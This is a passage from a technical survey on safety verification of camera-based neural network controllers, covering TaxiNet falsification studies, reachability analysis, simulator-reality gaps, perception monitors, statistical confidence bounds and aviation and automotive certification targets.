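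A command is acceptable in a state if the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps is at most λ, assuming perfect perception and the best possible choices afterwards. The model has the same five distance ranges and three headings as the earlier taxiing analysis, but adds random deviations in motion, such as those caused by wind. Scarbro and colleagues replaced the aircraft with a small simulated robot on a taxiway. They collected 5,500 images by placing the robot at random, and set aside 15% for calibration.

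They prove a bound for a shield with perfect perception. If the aircraft never reaches a state in which the shield forbids every command, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. Even for λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, the bound is 41% after 5 steps and 96% after 30, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing over a long run.

Scarbro and colleagues have no such theorem for imperfect perception. The guarantee for a single command would follow if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded aircraft sees, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes. The researchers suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, computing new sets and repeating the process, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

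Instead they measured how often the network returns each set of states and used PRISM to calculate the results for runs of up to 30 steps. The shield with conformal sets generally made failures less likely than one that used only the network's best estimate. With sets that contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft was also more likely to complete the run. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets became so large that often no command was acceptable in every state, so the aircraft got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the best-estimate shield.

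## Searches for failures of camera-based control

The conformal bounds for Mountain Car and the racing car come from runs drawn at random, so they describe how large a network's errors usually are. Falsification is a search for counterexamples, which here are runs in which those errors cause an accident. One such run refutes the claim that a system is safe throughout a range of conditions, even if many ordinary tests went well. If one run in a thousand is unsafe, a hundred random tests have a 90% chance of containing no failure.

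A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe, because unsafe runs may occur under conditions the program didn't try. A counterexample also doesn't show how common failures are, since the program may favour dangerous conditions. To find those conditions, it scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement, or by how far it broke it. If a vehicle has to stay within 1.5 metres of a line, a run that strays by at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one that strays by 4 metres scores −2.5. The program then tries more conditions like those with the lowest scores.

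### Boeing's taxiing network in a flight simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and runs them in a simulator. Boeing required the aircraft to always stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, a much stricter limit than the 8 metres in the taxiing models above. At first, Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they had no hints about where the network might fail.

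Each test was a 30-second run in the flight simulator X-Plane. VerifAI varied six parameters: the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centre line and point up to 30 degrees away from the line's direction, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement. They gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, and it then had to stay within that distance.

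Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. These aren't failure rates for ordinary taxiing, which rarely starts 8 metres off the line. But when Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time. The network's errors therefore caused the failures, not the controller or the difficult starting positions.

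Plots of the scores against each parameter showed several causes of failure. TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning but did well in the late morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

In a third pattern, which was harder to explain, the network did worse at 2 p.m. under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although the clear images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the camera image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

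Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as before.

| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of the test conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

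Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last version rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other two new versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers continued training one of the new networks with 20% more images. The network met the requirement in 85% of runs when the added images were general, but in only 73% when they all showed the intersection. Adding known failures to the training data can therefore make a network worse elsewhere.

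The new versions also had an advantage in these tests, because their training images came from the same range of conditions as the test runs. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform at other airports or in other weather. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

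### Starting positions that lead off the runway

Simulating runs one at a time leaves gaps between the starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, instead computed an approximation of the whole set of starting states from which TaxiNet steers an aircraft off a runway. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. For a starting state x, let

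V(x) = the smallest value of 10 − |y| during the run that starts at x,

where y is the distance from the centre line. The aircraft leaves the runway exactly when V(x) ≤ 0.

Solving a standard equation from control theory backwards from the edges of the runway gives V for all starting states at once. This requires only the steering command in each state, so no runs have to be simulated. Chakraborty and Bansal chose 101 values each for the sideways position, the distance along the runway and the heading. They rendered an image in X-Plane for each of the roughly one million combinations and recorded the steering command that resulted from TaxiNet's estimates.

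They also computed the unsafe set for perfect perception. Some states are unsafe even then, such as those where the aircraft is close to the edge, points outwards and has no room to turn. The unsafe set is larger with TaxiNet, and the difference is due to perception.

Most of the additional unsafe states lie near the runway's edges. When an aircraft is close to the edge and faces away from the centre, its camera captures only a small part of the runway, and the network's errors in these states are unusually large. The set is also larger on the right of the centre line than on the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures less of the runway from that side.

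The unsafe set was particularly large for runs starting 110 metres along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal followed a run from one of these unsafe states and found that the network mistook a painted marking at the side for the centre line. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely from the same state.

At 9 p.m. the aircraft was safe starting from this state without the patch, because the marking was too dark to mislead the network. But 190 metres along the runway, near the left edge, some states were safe in the morning and unsafe at night, when the network couldn't detect the centre line. Neither time of day is the worst case for the whole runway, so testing only in the poorest light would miss the failure caused by the marking.

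The reachability analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every state would take 67.5 days. A random search needed 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run, to find one failure caused by the marking. Random testing therefore finds a first example faster, if someone then recognises the cause, but the reachability analysis maps all the failures.

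The map is not a proof, however, because the method has no images from the states between grid points, which are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it. For a simulated indoor robot with five state variables instead of three, the same method needed 24 million points and 6.5 days. One of the failures it found was that the robot drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible.

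### From the simulator to hardware

In these studies, TaxiNet was trained on X-Plane images and the searches also took place in X-Plane, so the failures they found might not occur on a real runway. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that differences between a simulator and reality can change the verdict of an individual test. Detailed measurements of these differences are scarce. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) cites a review of 38 studies, few of which examined them in depth.

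Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving tests with a small real car and in a simulator. They also used mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software adds simulated objects to its camera images or depth measurements. They tested two systems, one that turned camera images directly into driving commands and one that used a depth sensor to detect obstacles. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

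| System and course | Failures, real car | Failures, simulator | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles in and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, room absent from the training data | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles in and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator showed too many failures in one case and too few in another. The camera network had learned from real images, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it, which probably explains the five failures in the first row. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it had no failures in eight runs with the real car. Perception errors that the simulator did not reveal therefore caused the four failures in the last row.

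They also measured how far the simulated sensor data differ from the real data. On a common image-similarity scale where identical images score 1, the simulator's images scored 0.21 to 0.23 and the mixed-reality images 0.81 to 0.93. The mixed-reality scores are high partly because most of each image is real. The average error in the depth measurements was about 11 centimetres in the simulator and 4 in mixed reality. These figures measure differences in the input to perception and can't be converted into an error in lane position, which a perception contract would need.

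The experiment was small and used simple indoor tracks and a simulator that is not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators.

A simulator built from photographs of the test site can match reality more closely. In *FalconWing*, Miao, Cui and colleagues (2025) used about 2,000 photographs of an indoor arena to build such a simulator for a 150-gram aircraft that lands using only a camera. They trained the controller entirely in this simulator, and it landed the aircraft in 10 of 10 simulated attempts and 8 of 10 real ones. Both failures followed a steep nose-down handover from the human pilot and flicker in the video signal.

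In the eight successful real landings, the aircraft touched down 51 centimetres from the centre line on average, compared with 38.5 centimetres in the simulated landings from the same estimated starting positions. (The paper gives 41 centimetres for the real landings, which is the total for the eight landings divided by all ten attempts.) The difference between the real and simulated landings includes errors in the model of the aircraft's motion as well as in perception. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%.

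### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

No search can cover every condition in advance, so researchers also build monitors that try to detect problems during operation. Some monitors measure how much an image differs from the training data. Others compare the estimates of several networks trained for the same task and raise an alarm when they disagree. The guard for the taxiing model used rules about neuron values for a similar purpose. Any of these monitors can raise an alarm over an error that doesn't matter for safety, or miss a small error that does.

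Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, trained a monitor to recognise images that precede an accident. They computed the unsafe sets for TaxiNet on three runways, at two times of day and in two cloud conditions. For each of the 12 combinations, they rendered 20,000 images and labelled an image unsafe if its state lay in the unsafe set. The monitor is a second network, trained to predict these labels from the image alone. If it predicts danger, a fallback controller takes over and might stop the aircraft.

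The tests used a new time of day, 5 p.m., at the three training airports and two new ones. Gupta and colleagues report the share of unsafe images that the monitor recognised and its accuracy over all images. Because overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on unsafe and safe images, the two figures also give a limit on the false alarm rate, the share of safe images that the monitor flagged.

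| Airport | Missed, clear | Missed, overcast | False alarms, clear | False alarms, overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 8.5% | 7.8% | at most 4.1% | at most 3.0% |
| Atlanta | 2.6% | 4.1% | at most 1.8% | at most 2.0% |
| Eielson | 6.8% | 6.3% | at most 2.3% | at most 2.0% |
| Newark (new) | 3.7% | 5.8% | at least 3.7% | at most 3.3% |
| San Francisco (new) | 9.7% | 9.4% | at least 10.3% | at most 9.4% |

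The paper labels the "clear" columns "cloudy", but describes the test conditions as clear and overcast.

At San Francisco under a clear sky, the monitor missed about one unsafe image in ten and flagged at least one safe image in ten. If it checked ten images per second, it would interrupt safe taxiing about once a second. A missed image need not lead to an accident if the monitor flags the next one, but successive images look alike, so it's likely to miss several in a row.

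The monitor is also a network trained on examples, so it can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal later used conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe images that the monitor misses (*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, 2024). That limit holds for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, where an alarm for unfamiliar conditions is least needed.

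The FalconWing aircraft has a simpler monitor, which compares successive video frames and alerts the pilot if they differ too much for a quarter of a second. It can detect a disturbed video signal, but it would not react to a clear picture of a runway unlike any in the training data.

### What a bound on typical errors leaves out

How much the rare errors matter depends on the controller. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) collected TaxiNet's errors on a test set of simulated runway images. They computed bounds that contain a chosen share of these errors, then assumed that the network makes the most harmful error within them at every moment. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and must stay on the runway for 20 seconds.

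The aircraft is safe with bounds that contain up to 99.68% of the test errors, but not with bounds that contain 99.7%. The 99.68% bounds leave out about three errors in a thousand. If the camera delivered ten images per second and the errors were independent, 47% of the 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside these bounds, and the proof would not cover those runs.

The unsafe result at 99.7% comes from assuming the most harmful error at every moment, so it doesn't mean that TaxiNet would drive the aircraft off the runway. Lin and colleagues also found controllers that remain safe with these bounds. A controller overcorrects if it responds too strongly to the estimated distance from the centre line, and it lets the aircraft drift off course if it responds too strongly to the estimated heading.

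Random tests seldom produce a long series of harmful errors. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover navigating in the dark, running 10,000 trials with random errors from each starting state. The estimated set of unsafe states had settled after 1,000 trials per state, yet it still missed many states from which a worst-case series of errors causes a collision. A tester could easily have concluded from the stable estimate that further tests were unnecessary.

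In the TaxiNet searches, the painted marking caused errors that steered the aircraft in the same direction in image after image. The aircraft drifted towards the edge, where the network is least accurate. A real series of errors can therefore be closer to the worst case than a random one.

An error that occurs in few images can also occur in many runs. The part of the runway where TaxiNet failed at the intersection makes up 7.5% of the 2,000 metres tested. A bound that contains 95% of the errors on evenly spaced images could exclude most of the errors from this part, even though an aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway passes through it every time.

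Searches for unsafe runs can help find gaps in a perception contract. If the safety proof and the motion model are correct, a run that starts inside the invariant and ends off the runway must contain at least one estimate outside the contract. Each such run therefore includes an image on which the network violates the contract, often in a location or lighting condition that a typical test set hardly covers. Developers can then exclude that condition from the safety claim or retrain the network.

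## How statistical estimates weaken the guarantee

The safety theorem shows that the car is safe if every estimate stays within the contract, which is weaker than showing that it is always safe. Miao and colleagues, like other groups, check that condition on recorded inputs and outputs. Such a test shows that most of the sampled estimates conformed. From that sample, one can infer with 90% confidence that at least a certain share of similar estimates would too. Both results are about images, so drawing conclusions about the car's safety takes several more assumptions.

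### Images and runs

The lane-keeping maps of Hsieh and colleagues use 300 images per cell. For a sample of that size, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 90% confidence that the true share of conforming estimates is at most √(ln 10 / 600) = 0.062 below the measured share. If all 300 estimates satisfy the contract, the true share is therefore at least 0.938 with 90% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any measured share, but its bound is looser than necessary when the share is close to 1. An exact calculation gives a tighter bound for a sample without violations. If the true share is p, the probability that 300 independent estimates all conform is p³⁰⁰. This probability is 10% at p = 0.992 and lower for any smaller p, so the true share is at least 0.992 with 90% confidence. With the same images and confidence level, the upper limit on the violation rate drops from 6.2% to 0.76%.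 For a cell in which 270 of 300 estimates conform, the exact calculation improves the bound less, raising the lower limit on the true share from 0.838 to about 0.87.

The safety theorem requires every estimate in a run to conform to the contract. At ten images per second, a ten-second run contains 100 estimates. Even after a test with no violations, the bound on the probability of a violation is 0.0076 per estimate. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation in the run is at most 100 × 0.0076, or 0.76, so all 100 estimates are guaranteed to conform only with probability at least 0.24.

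| Claim after 300 images without a violation, at 90% confidence | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| One new estimate conforms | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| All 100 estimates in a run conform, whatever the relation between errors | no guarantee | 0.24 |
| All 100 estimates in a run conform, if errors are independent | 0.002 | 0.46 |

The figure of 0.24 is low because the test draws single images at random, so it can't measure how violations cluster within runs. A violation rate of 0.76% could mean that 76% of runs contain exactly one violation each, or that 0.76% of runs consist entirely of violations and the rest contain none.

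Testing whole runs avoids the problem. If 230 independent runs contain no violation, we can be 90% confident that at least 99% of such runs are free of violations. These runs contain 23,000 images, about as many as the union bound would require for the same claim. But the images within a run can depend on each other in any way, and 230 ten-second runs take only 38 minutes. Geng and colleagues use the largest error in each run for the same reason.

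### Confidence in the estimate

The 90% confidence level means that if a team repeated the test many times with new images, the calculated limit would be too high in at most one repetition in ten. A map with 160 cells requires 160 such limits, so on average up to 16 of them could be too high, and the team would not know which ones.

To be 90% confident in all the limits at once, the team has to divide the permitted error of 0.1 among the cells. The amount subtracted then rises to √(ln 1,600 / 600) = 0.111. A cell without violations gets a limit of 0.889 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.976 from the exact calculation.

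Suppose that all 48,000 images on the map conform. Together they show that the violation rate averaged over the map is below 0.005%, so at least 99.5% of 100-image runs would be free of violations if those runs visited the cells as evenly as the test images do. But a car might spend the whole run in two or three cells, so a guarantee for any route has to use the cell limits, which allow a violation rate of 2.4%. At that rate, the sum of the violation probabilities reaches 1 after about four seconds of driving, and the guarantee is empty. To guarantee at least a 99% chance of no violations in a 100-image run through any cells, the team would need about 74,000 images per cell without a violation, or 11.8 million in all.

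*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* gives a nested guarantee, which states the probability of a safe run separately from the confidence in that probability. A single percentage would not distinguish "with 95% confidence, at least 70% of runs are safe" from "with 70% confidence, at least 95% of runs are safe."

Conformal prediction gives a single coverage figure, averaged over possible calibration sets. With a 95% target and 199 independent calibration runs, there is about a 10% chance that the bound covers less than 93% of new runs. A developer who needs firmer assurance of 95% coverage has to set a higher target or use more calibration runs.

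### Averages and conditions

If a tenth of the calibration runs take place at dawn and the rest in daylight, a bound that holds on 95% of all runs can hold on every daylight run and fail on half of the dawn runs, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In general, if a condition makes up a share w of the runs and the overall failure rate is α, the failure rate in that condition can be as high as α/w. A 95% guarantee can therefore hold even if the bound fails on every run in a condition that makes up 5% of the runs or less.

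The lane-keeping maps have the same weakness. Hsieh and colleagues sample evenly from three types of road and two kinds of light, so each combination accounts for about a sixth of the images. In a cell with 90% precision, the network could violate the contract on 60% of the images from one combination and on none of the others. A car stays in one combination, such as a six-lane road at dawn, for the whole run, so the average over all six is a poor estimate of the network's precision on that run.

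Developers can test each condition separately, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four of light and three types of road make 60. To show with 90% confidence that at least 95% of runs conform in every combination, developers would need 125 runs without a violation in each, or 7,500 in total. For a single condition, 45 runs would be enough.

This approach cannot fully handle continuous conditions such as sun angle. No finite data set contains runs at every possible angle, and without further assumptions, runs at 20 degrees provide no information about runs at 20.1. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that any method guaranteeing coverage at every value of a continuous variable, for every possible distribution, must give bounds too wide to be useful. Developers must either settle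 for averages over ranges or assume that the error changes gradually.

They can also separate only the conditions they have recorded. If nobody notes whether the lens was dirty, runs with a dirty lens remain part of the average. Geng and colleagues' regions depend on the vehicle's position, so each region's bound still averages over the weather and light in the calibration runs.

### Sampled and operating conditions

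The lane-keeping tests give every position, heading and condition equal weight, but real cars spend most of their time near the lane centre and encounter some lighting conditions far more often than others. If each situation is at most k times as likely on the road as in the test, the violation rate on the road is at most k times the test rate. With k = 10, a limit of 0.76% becomes 7.6%. For situations that never occurred in the test, no finite k exists, so the calculation gives no limit.

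The validation step in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces the unknown k with labelled data from the new environment. But it starts by assuming that all error ranges are equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation to each range. In a worked example, 28 estimates fall into four of 11 possible error ranges, and the seven ranges with no observations still get a combined probability of 7/39, or 18%.

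The Mountain Car test used 50 runs to validate a model with 1,008 tiles. Even if every run lasted the full 200 steps, each tile would receive only about ten estimates on average. The imaginary observations would hardly matter with thousands of estimates per tile, but in tiles with so few, low confidence values may reflect the starting assumption more than any change in the environment.

Developers can also trade a lower proven probability of safety for a higher confidence level, or the reverse. Raising the confidence level widens the intervals of the original model, so the new environment is more likely to fit inside them. But the wider intervals also include worse error frequencies, which lower the probability of safety that the model checker can prove. Because these numbers can change while the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, anyone who quotes one should also quote the other.

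### States that depend on the controller

A test on single images does not measure how an error affects later images. Suppose a network violates its contract on 0.1% of images near the centre line and 5% of images near the edge, and 2% of the test images come from near the edge. The average violation rate in the test is about 0.2%. In operation, a bad estimate can push the car towards the edge. If the car stays there for 20 images and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one more violation is 64%.

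Separate limits for each cell account for part of this effect, because developers can add up the violation rates along whatever route the car takes. As with the conformal bounds, only runs with the final controller account for all of it.

### A criticism of contract precision, and the replies

Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the abstractions of Hsieh and colleagues have only probabilistic guarantees of soundness, which "do not translate into probabilistic guarantees over the safety of the overall system". Hsieh and colleagues had already conceded much of this when they warned against reading precision as a probability of system safety.

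The criticism is right in practice. In principle, if the test images represented the images in a run, the union bound would convert precision into a lower bound on the probability of safety. But that bound is only 0.24 for a cell with a perfect record over 300 images, and a cell with 90% precision gets no useful bound. Knowing the operating distribution would not be enough either, because precision does not measure how errors cluster within a run.

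The taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues produces a probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but only by treating the images as independent. That assumption is hard to defend for a camera that takes ten pictures a second of the same stretch of tarmac. A contract proof doesn't need it, but covers only runs without contract violations. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether it is easier to defend assuming independence or assuming no violations.

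Cleaveland and colleagues further objected in 2025 that existing perception abstractions "do not (and often cannot) prove" that a model of a real object detector is conservative with respect to physical reality. Their own interval models come closer to this standard, but the proof still depends on a fitted curve and independent images.

Mitra, who helped introduce perception contracts, is a co-author of *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which criticises earlier methods for relying on bounded errors or a single known distribution. Its nested guarantee does provide a probability of system safety, but the bound can be very loose. In the waypoint experiment, the success rate proved using the model was at least 58%, yet every run succeeded in four test sets of 1,000 runs each from the same environment. Any one of those sets is enough to show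 a success rate of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence, without a model of perception.

Few methods improve on direct tests of the whole system when developers can run enough of them. A model is more useful when the controller or the starting position changes, because developers can reuse the perception data for each tile. The model can also show which errors contribute most to the risk.

The whole-run bounds of Geng and colleagues address the criticism most directly because they give a probability for an entire run. But that probability is still an average over conditions, and at 95% it allows one failure in 20 runs, which no airline would accept for landings.

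### Violations that cause no accident

These calculations put an upper limit on contract violations, and the accident rate may be far lower. Hsieh and colleagues expect a complete control system to tolerate occasional misclassifications better than an analysis of the network alone would suggest, because natural signals change smoothly. The simulated landings support this expectation. All 30 were safe, although a typical landing included about 14 estimates outside the contract.

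For example, the one-dimensional vehicle from the earlier proofs stays within 1 metre of the centre line if errors stay below 0.5 metres. Suppose it is 1 metre away when an error of 3 metres pushes it outwards. In the worst case, the offset grows to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.5 metres. A second consecutive error of this size takes it to 1.9 metres, and a third takes it past the 2-metre limit. A single such error is harmless if the next estimates are good, because the vehicle then moves back towards the centre.

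The probability of an accident therefore depends on how often large errors occur close together. If violations are independent and occur at a rate of 0.76%, the probability that three in a row begin at a given step is about 4 in 10 million. If each violation instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.0076 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.19%, which is more than 4,000 times as high. A network with independent violations and a network with clustered ones would have the same precision on a test set of single images.

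Smooth signals give the controller time to recover from an isolated error, but they also make an error likely to recur on the next image. To treat some violations as harmless, developers have to measure how many images in a row have errors over whole runs. They could also write a contract that permits a limited number of violations within a given time, and prove that the vehicle stays safe despite them.

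### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has a numerical standard for comparison. In the advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a catastrophic failure condition of a large aircraft as acceptable only if its average probability is of the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same figure. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe.

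Regulators derived the number from accident records. Serious accidents used to occur about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so each could contribute one accident per billion hours.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 10% when λT = 2.303. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ with 90% confidence would therefore take 2.3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 260 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 3.9 billion hours.

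The figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, which may involve several components, rather than to each estimate a network makes. But if one bad estimate could cause a catastrophe, a network processing ten camera images per second would need a violation rate below 3 in 10¹⁴ images. The upper limit obtained from 300 images without a violation is more than 100 billion times higher.

The targets are less demanding for less severe failures, at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Leaving a taxiway at walking pace might count as major. The required test would then take 230,000 hours, which is long but conceivable for a fleet. Landing off the edge of a runway at full speed would be more severe, so it would need a stricter target and a longer test. Whether statistical evidence about perception can be enough therefore depends on how severe the consequences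 of a failure are.

### Aviation and automotive guidance

For conventional software, regulators accept a strict development process in place of tests that demonstrate a 10⁻⁹ failure rate. In this process, engineers trace every piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. No individual weight in a perception network has such a requirement, which is one reason aviation authorities have had to write new guidance.

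EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in a 2024 concept paper on Level 1 and Level 2 applications, which assist people or work with them in a team. EASA asks applicants to define the operating conditions, justify that the data are complete and representative, and keep the test data independent of the training data. Applicants should also set quantitative limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data, test its robustness, and monitor whether the system is within its operating conditions. The concept paper does not specify how to use statistical evidence about a network in the safety assessment when the target is 10⁻⁹. Păsăreanu and colleagues present their failure probabilities as a possible step towards filling such gaps in quantitative evaluation.

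A perception contract fits this framework fairly well. It gives a reason for a particular accuracy requirement, which the applicant would otherwise have to choose by judgement, and ties that requirement to stated operating conditions. But it does not supply representative data or an acceptable violation rate.

ISO 21448 (2022), an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a component failure, such as when low sun hides a lane marking. It requires developers to look for such triggering conditions, reduce the risk from those they find, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on data sets, safety requirements and assurance arguments for AI components. Neither document sets a universal error rate for perception.

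The European Commission's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for the vehicle as a whole. Demonstrating this rate with 90% confidence would take 23 million hours of driving without a fatality, or more than a billion kilometres at 50 kilometres per hour. Manufacturers therefore combine road tests with simulation and analysis, so their evidence again depends partly on how well simulated images represent real ones.

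### Redundancy and prior evidence

Two perception systems can have a much lower failure rate than one if they rarely fail together. Suppose that each fails dangerously in one hour out of 10,000, and that the vehicle is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, both fail in one hour out of 100 million. If 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, both fail in about one hour out of 200,000. The shared causes then account for almost all of the risk, so making each system more accurate reduces the risk very little unless it also removes those causes.

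Independent failures are hard to achieve even when separate teams write the software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two networks trained on similar images and used in the same fog are likely to fail together too. A camera and a satellite positioning receiver share fewer causes of failure, but their errors still need to be tested together.

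A monitor with a safe fallback also helps, since detecting a failure can prevent an accident. The taxiing monitor in the earlier experiments missed between 2.6% and 9.7% of unsafe images, so it could reduce the rate of undetected unsafe images by a factor of 10 to 38. That is worthwhile, but going from one failure per 1,000 hours to one per billion hours requires a reduction by a factor of a million.

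Prior evidence can shorten a test only if that evidence is already strong. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate and initially treats all rates as equally likely. After the observer sees T hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is T/(T + t). For such an observer, a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of working for 1,000 more.

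Suppose that a design review justifies a 90% belief that a system has no dangerous flaw, and leaves a 10% probability of a flaw that causes one failure per 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of the flaw drops to 0.07%. If the flaw would cause only one failure per 100 million hours, the same test leaves its probability at 10%. Testing quickly rules out frequent failures, but the belief that very rare ones are absent needs other evidence. The proof about the controller can provide such evidence for its part of the system, but no comparable proof exists for the camera and the network.

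Developers could also try to extrapolate from the size of the errors they observe. If errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, a bound of 1.5 metres would be six standard deviations away, and only about two estimates in a billion would exceed it. A few thousand images would be enough to estimate that standard deviation, but not to show that the normal distribution still holds so far from the data. For example, measurements of TaxiNet's usual scatter around the centre line would not have predicted the error it made when it mistook a painted marking for that line.
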